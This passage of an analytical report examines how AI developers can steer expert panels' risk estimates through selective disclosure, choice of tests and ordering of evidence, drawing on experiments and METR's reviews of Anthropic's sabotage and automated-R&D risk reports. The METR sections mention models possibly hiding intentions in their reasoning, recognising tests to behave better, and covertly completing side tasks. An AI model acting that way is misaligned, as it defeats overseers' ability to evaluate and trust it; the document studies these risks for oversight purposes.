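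P(hazardous | pass) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 8.7%

Now suppose the developer ran ten independent tests of this kind and the packet has room for one, so it chose a pass. The panel has learned only that at least one test out of ten came out well. A safe model is almost certain to manage that, but a hazardous model will manage it too with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. So the calculation becomes:

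P(hazardous | at least one pass in ten) = (0.3 × 0.89) / (0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 1.00) = 28%

If the panel starts at 30%, a true statement in the packet that a test was passed should lower its estimate by 21 percentage points, to 9%, if the developer ran only that test, and by two points, to 28%, if the developer picked the pass from ten tests. These are drops of 0.65 and 0.05 in base-10 log-odds. The estimate should be 13% if the developer picked the pass from two tests and 22% if it picked from five. With fifty tests, the pass would provide no evidence and the estimate should stay at 30%.

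The naive panel's error gets worse when the packet has room for more results and the developer fills the extra space with passes, as the next table shows.

| Passes shown, from ten tests | Estimate at face value | Estimate that allows for selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.4% |

The naive panel's estimate is about a third of what it should be with one pass, and about a sixtieth with five. The right-hand column falls too, because few hazardous models pass five tests out of ten. Even hand-picked evidence is therefore informative if there is enough of it. But a long list of passes can mislead a panel far more than a single pass if the panel doesn't ask how many tests there were.

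Real tests are not independent. If all ten measured nearly the same thing, a model that passed one would usually pass the others, so choosing among them would give the developer little advantage and the right answer would be closer to 8.7%. A developer gains most from selection when it has many different tests that often disagree, which fairly describes AI safety testing today.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with almost this structure. In each round, a "sender" knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw balls drawn from it, marked A to D. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender could show a "receiver" one or three of the balls, and earned more when the receiver gave red a higher probability. The researchers varied how many balls the sender had to choose from, up to 50, and receivers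 knew the number. The 414 participants were students at Columbia and New York University.

Most senders showed their best balls, and receivers allowed for this, but not enough. They became more sceptical as the number of balls the sender could choose from grew. After seeing a single A, receivers gave red an average probability of 82% if it was the only ball drawn, which is exactly right, and 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. With 50 balls even the yellow urn almost always produces an A, so the right answer would have been 50% if every sender had shown the best ball. Some senders were more honest than that, which raises the right answer a little, but receivers in this version were still about ten points too optimistic on average.

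In the versions of the experiment that Farina and colleagues describe in detail, between 9% and 18% of senders were what the researchers call "deception averse". When the urn was yellow, they held back the flattering balls, at some cost to themselves. Presumably some developers, or at least some of their employees, would likewise refuse to put a lucky pass in a packet. A panel that could identify them could discount their evidence less, but identifying them would require knowing the developer's staff quite well.

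Receivers did not always gain from seeing more balls. Farina and colleagues measured the correlation between receivers' guesses and the true colour. When senders had ten balls to choose from, the correlation rose from 0.26 if they could show one to 0.62 if they could show three. When they had 50, it was 0.23 for one ball and 0.15 for three, a difference that could be chance. By this measure, a panel would gain little from seeing three results instead of one if the developer had 50 to choose from.

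### Why silence ought to be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that withholding evidence doesn't help an informed party that can prove what it knows, because a rational audience can force it to reveal everything. Suppose four developers have measured the risk from their models at 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. They can withhold a measurement but can't fake one, and each wants the panel's estimate to be as low as possible.

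If all four developers stayed silent, the panel would assume the average, 2.5%, for each. The developers at 1% and 2% would therefore do better to publish. Once they have, the panel knows that any developer still silent is at 3% or 4%, so it assumes 3.5%, and the developer at 3% publishes too. The panel can then infer that the last developer is at 4%, even if that developer publishes nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

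By this argument, if the panel knew that the developer had run ten tests and could easily have shown them all, it should take the one reported pass to mean that the other nine were failures. A safe model would almost never fail nine times, so the panel should be practically certain that the model is hazardous. The same sentence in the packet can therefore justify an estimate of 8.7%, 28% or nearly 100%, depending on what the panel believes the developer could have shown.

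People don't reliably treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to a second player, who then acted on what they knew. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the second players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. On average, the informed players predicted this correctly, and how much they withheld depended on how they expected the second players to react.

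In the version of the urn game with a single ball, senders showed it only 66% of the time, and receivers who were shown nothing overestimated the probability of red by about ten percentage points. Those participants had already played at least 15 rounds and seen the true colour after each, feedback that a panel on AI catastrophe doesn't get. Receivers' errors were about as large when senders showed nothing as when they showed hand-picked balls, but senders with ten or more balls almost always showed some, so selection caused more error overall. Farina and colleagues doubt that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of items helps much, because senders with plenty to choose from already show that many and choose which ones to show.

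### When silence should not be bad news

Even a perfectly rational panel can't always rely on unravelling, because the argument assumes that the panel knows what evidence the developer has. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that the argument doesn't hold if the informed party might have nothing to reveal. Suppose there is a single test, with the same pass rates as before, and the developer would publish a pass but suppress a fail. If the panel is sure that the developer ran the test, it should treat silence as a fail and raise its estimate from 30% to 77%. If the panel thinks there is only an even chance that the developer ran it, silence should raise the estimate to just 41%. A developer with a bad result is then better off keeping quiet, because the panel can't distinguish it from a developer that never ran the test.

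Publishing also takes staff time, and the results can expose the company to lawsuits or help its competitors. Suppose each of the four developers would accept a rise of up to 1.2 percentage points in the panel's estimate to avoid publishing. The one at 1% still publishes. The panel then assumes that a silent developer is at 3%, the average of the others. Publishing would lower the panel's estimate of the developer at 2% by only one point, so that developer stays silent and the unravelling stops. Its silence makes it look worse than it is and makes the developer at 4% look better.

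The hardest case for a panel is secrecy with a legitimate reason. If a developer would withhold a result on how well its model helps with making a virus whatever the outcome, then withholding it is no evidence about the outcome, and the likelihood ratio is 1. But a developer that wants to hide a failure can give the same reason. Suppose security rules would block publication half the time regardless of the result, and the developer hides its failures the rest of the time. The numbers are then the same as for the test that may not exist, and a panel that sees no result is again justified in estimating 41%. This puts an honest developer at a disadvantage, because the panel raises its estimate even when the missing result was a pass. Readers of the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 report were in the same position as this panel, because Anthropic had cut passages from that version,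 though METR could read them. Even a bare log of withheld items would help a panel, because it would at least know what exists.

Because of these failures, a panel can't reasonably assume that every missing result is unfavorable. For each one, it has to judge whether the developer probably has the result, could have shared it easily, and would also have withheld a favorable one. The experiments suggest that panels are more likely to infer too little from missing results than too much.

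### Choosing which tests to run

A developer might promise to publish the full result of every test it runs. This would stop it from hiding results, but it would still choose which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this choice alone can help an interested party, even when the audience is fully rational and knows which tests were chosen and why.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge starts with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty and will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its outcome honestly. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent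 ones. When it points to guilt, the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. This happens in 60% of cases, twice as often as with a perfect investigation, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get more convictions.

The same thing can happen with a model that has a 30% chance of being hazardous. Suppose a regulator will allow its release if a panel puts the chance at 10% or less. The model would pass a perfect test 70% of the time. The developer does better with a less accurate test, one that passes every safe model and about 26% of hazardous ones. After a pass, the panel correctly puts the risk at 10%, the most the regulator will accept, and the model is released. This test raises the chance of release to about 78%, but one in ten of the models released this way is hazardous.

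The developer's gain comes from the regulator's cut-off, not from any error by the panel. A rational panel's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to its starting estimate. Here, a 78% chance of 10% and a 22% chance of 100% average out to 30%. No choice of tests can lower that average if the developer and the panel start from the same beliefs. But the developer can choose tests that put the estimate just under the cut-off as often as possible, accepting a few disastrous results that would have led to a refusal anyway. If no decision depended on the panel's number, a developer that cared equally about each percentage point would gain nothing from its choice of tests, and one that cared equally about each tenfold reduction would do best with the most revealing tests available.

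The result also predicts when a developer will prefer not to test. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor gains from an investigation because the judge would otherwise acquit. A developer whose model would be released by default has no such incentive. If the panel already estimated the risk at 5%, new tests could only put the release in doubt.

Developers and panels often start from different beliefs, however, and this changes the incentives. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. No experiment helps the politician if both start with the same beliefs, but the argument for this no longer holds if their beliefs differ. Suppose a developer sincerely believes there is only a 5% chance that its model is hazardous, while the panel puts the chance at 30%. In the earlier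 test, safe models pass 90% of the time and hazardous ones 20%, so the developer sees about an 87% chance that its model will pass. The panel's estimate would go to 8.7% after a pass and 77% after a fail, so the developer expects it to fall to 18% on average. A developer that privately put the chance of hazard at 60% would expect the panel's estimate to rise to 44%.

A confident developer should therefore welcome informative tests, so reluctance to run an obvious one is some evidence that it has private doubts. This evidence is weak because tests are expensive and slow, and a developer close to a release may skip one for reasons unrelated to its beliefs.

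The theory probably understates a developer's advantage in one respect. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how often each outcome would occur in each state of the world. A judge may have some idea of how often a forensic test implicates innocent people, but hardly anyone knows how often a hazardous AI model would pass a given safety test, because researchers have few confirmed hazardous models to try it on. If 26% of hazardous models would pass a test but the panel believes only 5% would, the panel will conclude after a pass that the risk is about 2% when it is 10%.

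### The developer's reasons for selecting

A developer can argue that it has to leave some evidence out. An exact description of its monitoring would help an attacker, or possibly a future model, get around it. Test results on biological weapons may be dangerous to publish. Training details are valuable to competitors, and incident records can contain customers' private data. These are stronger reasons against publishing the material than against showing it to a few panel members under a confidentiality agreement, but every additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

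Secrecy of this kind can also count against the developer, because the evidence missing from a packet may be favorable. If the developer can't describe its best safeguard, a panel that doesn't know about it will overestimate the risk.

Someone also has to select the relevant evidence, because Anthropic's August 2026 report already ran to 186 pages and a company's test logs would be far longer. The people who ran the tests are often best placed to do this. Their selection can even add information. In the urn game, three balls that the sender picked from ten were a better guide to the urn's colour than three drawn at random. Ten draws from the red urn nearly always include three As, while ten from the yellow urn rarely do, so a sender who can't produce three As has probably drawn from the yellow one. An ideal receiver's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.82 with the truth when the sender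 chose from ten balls, compared with 0.73 when the sender had only three. The actual receivers barely benefited, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.59. To benefit from a developer's selection, a panel would have to understand how it was made.

Giving a panel everything would cause its own problems, because a panel that spends its week working through raw logs may have little attention left for what isn't in them. Enke found that people were less attentive to missing numbers when the visible ones were harder to process. When participants had to average awkward values like 104, 128 and 148 instead of a row of 130s, the missing numbers were no harder to work out, but participants neglected them more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the missing numbers and 1 means not correcting at all.

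Including weak evidence can also distort an estimate. The psychologists Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow found that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely than if they had received no evidence (Brown University, 2011). In one of their examples, a Senate bill offers a $250 tax credit to people who buy hybrid or electric cars. The credit is a reason to expect a few more of these cars, but it may lead people to judge the prediction by that weak reason alone and forget the better ones. If panel members react in the same way, a developer could raise their estimate of the risk by adding a trivial safeguard to its packet, or lower it by adding a trivial incident.

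## Does the order of the evidence change the estimate?

A developer could also influence a panel without leaving anything out, if an item's place in the packet affects how much weight panelists give it. Under Bayes' theorem, the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the estimate. Suppose a panel starts at 0.1%, then reads about an incident that is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming and a safeguard test result that is ten times likelier if none is. The incident multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten and the test result divides them by ten, so the panel should end at 0.1% whichever it reads first. Order shouldn't matter even if one item changes what the other means, because the likelihood ratio for the pair is the same in either order.

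The exception is when the order is itself evidence. Six months without an incident are more reassuring if they came after the last incident than if they came before it. And if a developer describes its worst incident on page 170, a panel might reasonably suspect that the developer hoped few people would read about it.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an influential account of how people depart from this benchmark in their 1992 paper *Order effects in belief updating*. In their belief-adjustment model, people hold a belief between 0 and 1 and adjust it after each new item. For evidence that counts for or against a claim, the adjustments are:

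after favourable evidence: new belief = old belief + b × (1 − old belief) × strength

after unfavourable evidence: new belief = old belief − a × old belief × strength

Here a and b are the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, where 1 is full sensitivity. Suppose the claim is that a model's safeguards are adequate. A fully sensitive panel member starts at 0.5 and reads one favourable and one unfavourable item, each of strength 0.5.

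| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Unfavourable first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The unfavourable item halves the member's current belief. The drop is 0.375 if the belief has just risen to 0.75, but only 0.25 if it is still 0.5. Evidence therefore has a larger effect when it contradicts a strong current belief. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

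In both rows the last item has more influence on the final belief, a pattern psychologists call recency. The gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths and the two sensitivities, whatever the member's starting belief. The gap is 0.25 here and would be about 0.06 if both sensitivities were one half. Order makes no difference when both items point the same way.

For a tiny risk, the gap is small in percentage points but can still be large as a ratio. Suppose a fully sensitive member puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and reads a reassuring item of strength 0.5 and an alarming item of strength 0.001. If the alarming item comes first, the estimate rises to 0.2% and then halves to 0.1%. If it comes last, the estimate halves to 0.05% and then rises to 0.15%. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments described below concern beliefs much nearer the middle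 of the scale.

According to Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, the model's prediction depends on when people give their numbers. If a task is short and simple, the last item should have the most influence when people give a number after every item, and the first item should when they give only one at the end. If a task is complex, the last item should have the most influence either way, because people can't hold everything in mind and so update as they go. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected people to become less sensitive to new evidence during a long series, which would give early items more weight. A packet built around a risk report like Anthropic's is both complex and long, so the model gives no clear prediction for it.

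### Auditors

Auditors were well suited to testing the model because they collect evidence piece by piece. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors read two good and two bad facts about a company's internal controls. After each fact, they revised their belief that the controls could prevent material errors. Some read the good facts first and others read the bad facts first, and the later facts had more influence.

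*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that training people didn't remove the effect, and that the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. Experience seems to help more than training. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced the effect. But hardly anyone has assessed as many packets about AI catastrophe as an experienced auditor has assessed sets of controls.

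### Jurors and judges

Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who gave a probability of guilt after every piece ended at 67% on average when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. The order made no reliable difference for those who judged each side's evidence as a set.

The participants also said how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if they were innocent. The piece-by-piece estimates roughly matched what Bayes' theorem gives for those answers. So the order seems to have changed how strong the evidence looked, rather than how people combined it. A panel could apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still reach an estimate that depends on the order.

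Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, found a recency effect even when people gave their probability only at the end. In their second experiment, 332 participants read twelve pieces of information about an employee accused of stealing from a safe. They could read each piece only once. Halfway through, the researchers asked some of them which verdict they leaned towards. The table gives that group's results as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

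| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final probability of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The people who leaned most towards guilt halfway through were the least likely to convict at the end. They may have overcorrected for their first impression.

The order of evidence also affects professional judges. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), Wojciechowski, White and colleagues gave summaries of six real Polish cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half came last, by 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors, 0.08 among attorneys and 0.21 among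 lay people. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants read the cases unsupervised, but a supervised repeat with students also found that later evidence had more influence. The researchers had picked cases in which each half pointed clearly one way, which is rarely true of the evidence in a real briefing packet.

In *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*, Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent all 1,831 Swiss criminal judges a filmed trial with three witnesses in one of six orders. The 208 who replied convicted less often when a defence eyewitness with no ties to the defendant spoke last. Their ratings of how much each witness's evidence was worth did not reflect this effect. An organiser who asks panel members which items mattered most may therefore miss an order effect.

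Other studies have found the opposite effect or none. In Pennington's mock trials (*Witnesses and Their Testimony*, 1982), jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. Enescu and Kuhn add that an overnight break between the two sides reversed this, perhaps because jurors had forgotten some of the earlier evidence. This matters for panels that work over days or weeks. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues found a recency effect in 407 law students' ratings of the likelihood of guilt, but no effect on their conviction rates. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a study in which family doctors' diagnoses showed a recency effect. The effect did not appear when other researchers revisited the task in 2018 with a different layout and no initial judgement.

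Recency is the most common result in these studies, and the effect is moderate. The odds of guilt differed between the two extreme orders by a factor of about 2.2 in Qiao and Lagnado's piece-by-piece group and 1.6 in Engel and colleagues' second experiment. Such a shift would turn an estimate of 0.1% into about 0.16% to 0.22%. The shift is somewhat smaller than the factor of two to three that a tenfold change in the developer's figure might cause. It also assumes that all the evidence on one side comes before all the evidence on the other.

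### A few people may cause most of the effect

The average effect of order can hide large differences between people. In Sarnoff (2025), *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, participants saw four signals about which of two states was true and gave a probability after each. The order affected only a quarter to a third of them, but those people overreacted when the last signal contradicted the earlier ones. Their final estimates were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the contradictory signal came earlier. An effect confined to a minority like this might not show up in a panel's median.

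People may also give too little weight to their existing beliefs when they update. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows that this habit produces recency, because each new item dilutes all the earlier ones. Discounting a belief close to zero also pushes it towards even odds, so for a very small risk the number of updates could distort the estimate more than their order does. If a panel member keeps only 90% of the old log-odds at each step, and reads the incident and the safeguard test from the start of this section, the estimate ends at about 0.47% with the incident last and 0.29% with it first. The right answer is 0.1% in both cases. Superforecasters may be less prone to underweighting their existing beliefs.

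Asking for an estimate after each part of a packet may change the effect of order, but the evidence is mixed. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' study, people who rated the first half of a case gave more extreme final ratings in the direction of the second half. Engel and colleagues found that asking for a leaning halfway through did not change the order effect. In Qiao and Lagnado's second experiment, people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side all at once. The recency effect was no longer reliable, but the averages still differed by five points in the same direction, and a study with 93 participants could easily have missed a modest effect. Organisers who want an intermediate estimate might do best to present everything that follows it together.

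### Rearranging a packet

A packet would normally describe what a model can do before describing its safeguards, since a safeguard makes little sense until the reader knows what it guards against. If panel members give more weight to what they read last, this order favours the developer. Putting the capability results last would probably raise the panel's estimate, particularly if members gave a number after each part. Neither order is neutral. Alternating the two, with each capability next to the safeguard meant to contain it, comes closest to the mixed order in Engel and colleagues' experiment, which gave a result between the extremes.

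The effect of where the developer's summary appears is harder to judge. A summary at the end would benefit from recency, while one at the beginning could give readers a story into which they fit the rest of the evidence. Jurors seem to build such stories, and Wojciechowski and colleagues cite research in which people reached stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence was arranged as a narrative. A report with a summary at the front and a conclusion at the back would have some of both advantages. Unlike Engel and colleagues' participants, panel members can reread a document, which should weaken any effect that comes from forgetting.

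In a group discussion, the first speaker can also change what the others say. If one member opens with the monitoring system, the next may also talk about monitoring and never mention a worrying incident. The belief-adjustment model doesn't cover this, since it assumes that the items stay the same and only their order changes. Collecting private estimates first, as in the IDEA protocol, preserves what each member thought before anyone spoke. But the last speaker before the second round of estimates may still have extra influence on those estimates.

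### When the panel sees the developer's figure

An organiser who moves a summary from the front of the packet to the back usually moves the developer's figure too, and the two changes may have opposite effects. Enescu and Kuhn describe a 2005 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which the prosecution gained by naming its sentence first, apparently because the defence then built its case around the prosecution's details. A side in court may therefore benefit from naming a number first but presenting its evidence last.

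Advice that people see after making their own estimate influences them about as strongly as an anchor they see beforehand. Delaying a figure may therefore change a panel's final estimate less than organisers hope. The more certain benefit of delaying it is that the panel can first record an estimate made without seeing it.

### What remains untested on AI risk

No known experiment has given panels the same packet about an AI model in different orders. This leaves open whether safeguards count for more when panels read about them after capabilities, whether a developer's summary has more influence at the start or the end, and how much the first speaker in a discussion matters. It is also unclear whether the contrast effect holds for probabilities far below 1%. A single alarming incident might greatly raise the estimate of a panel that thinks catastrophe almost impossible, or the panel might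 dismiss it as a fluke.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) rearranged fixed sets of scientific evidence and found that language models gave too much weight to what came first. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this bias by about 0.5 decibels, or 0.05 in log-odds. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), an AI agent playing a paediatrician changed its belief in a diagnosis depending on the order in which it consulted agents playing other specialists. Panels of AI models, like the one the Forecasting Research Institute runs, may therefore need separate tests for order effects. If people give more weight to the last item and models to the first, the same briefing materials could push a human panel and an AI panel in opposite directions.

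## What have outside reviews of AI developers shown about control of the evidence?

The evidence on anchoring, omission and order comes mostly from laboratory experiments, courts and audits. Only a handful of real cases involve AI developers, and the best documented are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR is a non-profit evaluator, not a forecasting panel, and it doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. A small team goes through the company's argument claim by claim and rates the reasoning, the information and its own agreement. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical objection would probably change the main conclusion. These reviews show how a developer's evidence reaches outsiders and how much of it they can pass on, but they can't show how much briefing materials change a panel's estimate.

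### An answer that changed when METR asked again

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed about ten weeks of exchanges with Anthropic. The company had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full report, an internal review and other unpublished material. It then listed the assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one.

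One assumption was that training had not pushed the model to clean up its written reasoning. A model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A panel given the first answer in its briefing packet would have had no reason to question it.

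METR had fewer ways to check the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account wasn't substantially inconsistent with the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into its newer models.

An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one contained 9 minor and 3 significant issues. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later.

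### Two reviews of one report

METR published two versions of its next review, so readers can compare them. Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR had updated its review by the next day. METR published both versions of the review on 12 March (METR, 2026).

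| | Review of the February version | Review of the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The overall risk is "very low but not negligible" | Agree | Agree |

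Between the two versions, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, but of the 15 claims it rated, only the one about training got a better rating. The overall conclusion is the same, word for word. METR's two main objections also stayed the same: the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, and there was little evidence to put an upper limit on what it could do.

METR finished its February review after receiving answers to its questions. Those answers had settled three objections and reduced a fourth from significant to minor. There is no record of what METR thought after reading the report alone, so a comparison that starts from the February review captures only the effect of the revised report.

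### Learning, a better text or accommodation?

Most of the change between the two versions seems to come from improvements to the text. Both significant issues that METR dropped concerned Anthropic's argument. METR had complained that the company considered only one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals. It had also asked for a clearer account of the abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably one that a test could prove wrong. Five of the six minor issues were also about reasoning, and in two of them METR objected only that Anthropic hadn't explained a claim. Anthropic could fix problems like these by rewriting a paragraph, without making the model any safer, which may be why the overall rating stayed the same.

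METR learned new facts mainly from its private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. A panel that received only the corrected score would have become less worried about covert action without becoming more worried about the other experiments.

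There are some grounds for suspecting that METR accommodated Anthropic. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication and saw a draft before METR finished. METR also softened one of its remaining objections. It first wrote that the changes since the previous model were large enough that the previous model's good behaviour was not strongly reassuring. The second version said the changes were only "plausibly" large enough. METR discloses that it reworded one minor issue on this subject to reveal less about what Anthropic had told it. The softer wording may come from that edit or from new test results.

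However, METR published the list of issues it had dropped, kept both main objections and remained uncertain whether the model could hide dangerous goals. A reviewer trying to please the company would probably not have done all that, so there is little sign that METR accommodated the company on the individual points.

The overall rating is harder to judge, because METR had read Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" before reaching the same conclusion in the same words. As with the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, no second group assessed the same material without seeing the author's rating. The phrase is also vague enough that reviewers with very different numbers in mind could all accept it.

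### How five of sixteen became none

Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests of autonomous work. To argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace its researchers, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, three said the model could likely be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed it could be done within three months.

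The company explained that these employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but only people whose answers implied a higher risk got a follow-up message. If the question was easy to misread, some of the other 11 may have misread it in the opposite direction, and apparently nobody asked them. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

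In its next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate summary was that 15 people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, and one hadn't directly answered.

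Even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence, because "less than 50%" was the lowest probability employees could choose. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported zero. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level in the company's safety policy. The label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could anchor people towards understating what the model could do. It recommended neutral wording and either adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting employees enter any percentage.

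Anthropic had disclosed the first answers in the model's system card. But a panel given the risk report without the system card would have read "0 of 16" without learning that nearly a third of the respondents had first answered the other way. Anthropic controlled the survey's wording, the follow-up and the one-line summary, and each may have made the result more reassuring.

### A conclusion that METR accepted for other reasons

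Anthropic relied mainly on the survey in a section of its February 2026 risk report, where it concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the evidence in it did not adequately support the conclusion. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

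METR agreed anyway, because it had tested the model itself and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It would have asked for much more information and might have graded some of its objections as critical. This comparison is probably the closest thing on record to a measurement of what a developer's packet contributes, because the same reviewers considered the same claim both ways. However, METR's answer without the outside evidence is hypothetical, since METR already knew that evidence when it gave the answer.

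In this case, the outside evidence made METR more confident in the developer's rating, but that evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model. METR also wrote in the two sabotage reviews that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would have no record of public use.

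METR again wrote two versions of this review. In the second, it removed one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. METR's verdict on the presentation of the evidence therefore improved from a significant issue to no issues before Anthropic had made the corrections. The main finding in both versions was that the evidence was inadequate.

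### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also had a public and a private version, which differed on an important number. The company's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that makes progress in AI research twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. Anthropic had updated this threshold since the February report. The commentator Markus Brinsa compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

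| | Anthropic's position on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but plausibly above 2 overall |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

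The public wording was true and Anthropic could defend it, because the company's best guess was below 2, it thought even that guess was more likely too high than too low, and 1.97 came from a single indicator. But the wording omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and that the company thought the true value might be over it. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have guessed 1.5. Anthropic's models would make eighteen months of ordinary progress in a year at 1.5, and nearly two years' worth at 1.97. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel showed that expecting faster progress can raise experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe several-fold.

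For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private version and much other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The fuller evidence therefore led METR to question Anthropic's position on the threshold, but not its risk rating. A forecasting panel might have reacted differently, because its members could adjust a numerical estimate by an amount too small to turn "low" into "moderate".

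### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR did that review as part of a larger investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes 11 weeks of work between August and October. METR examined staffing data, employee surveys, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa notes that METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

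Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Estimates from benchmarks alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Lorica adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

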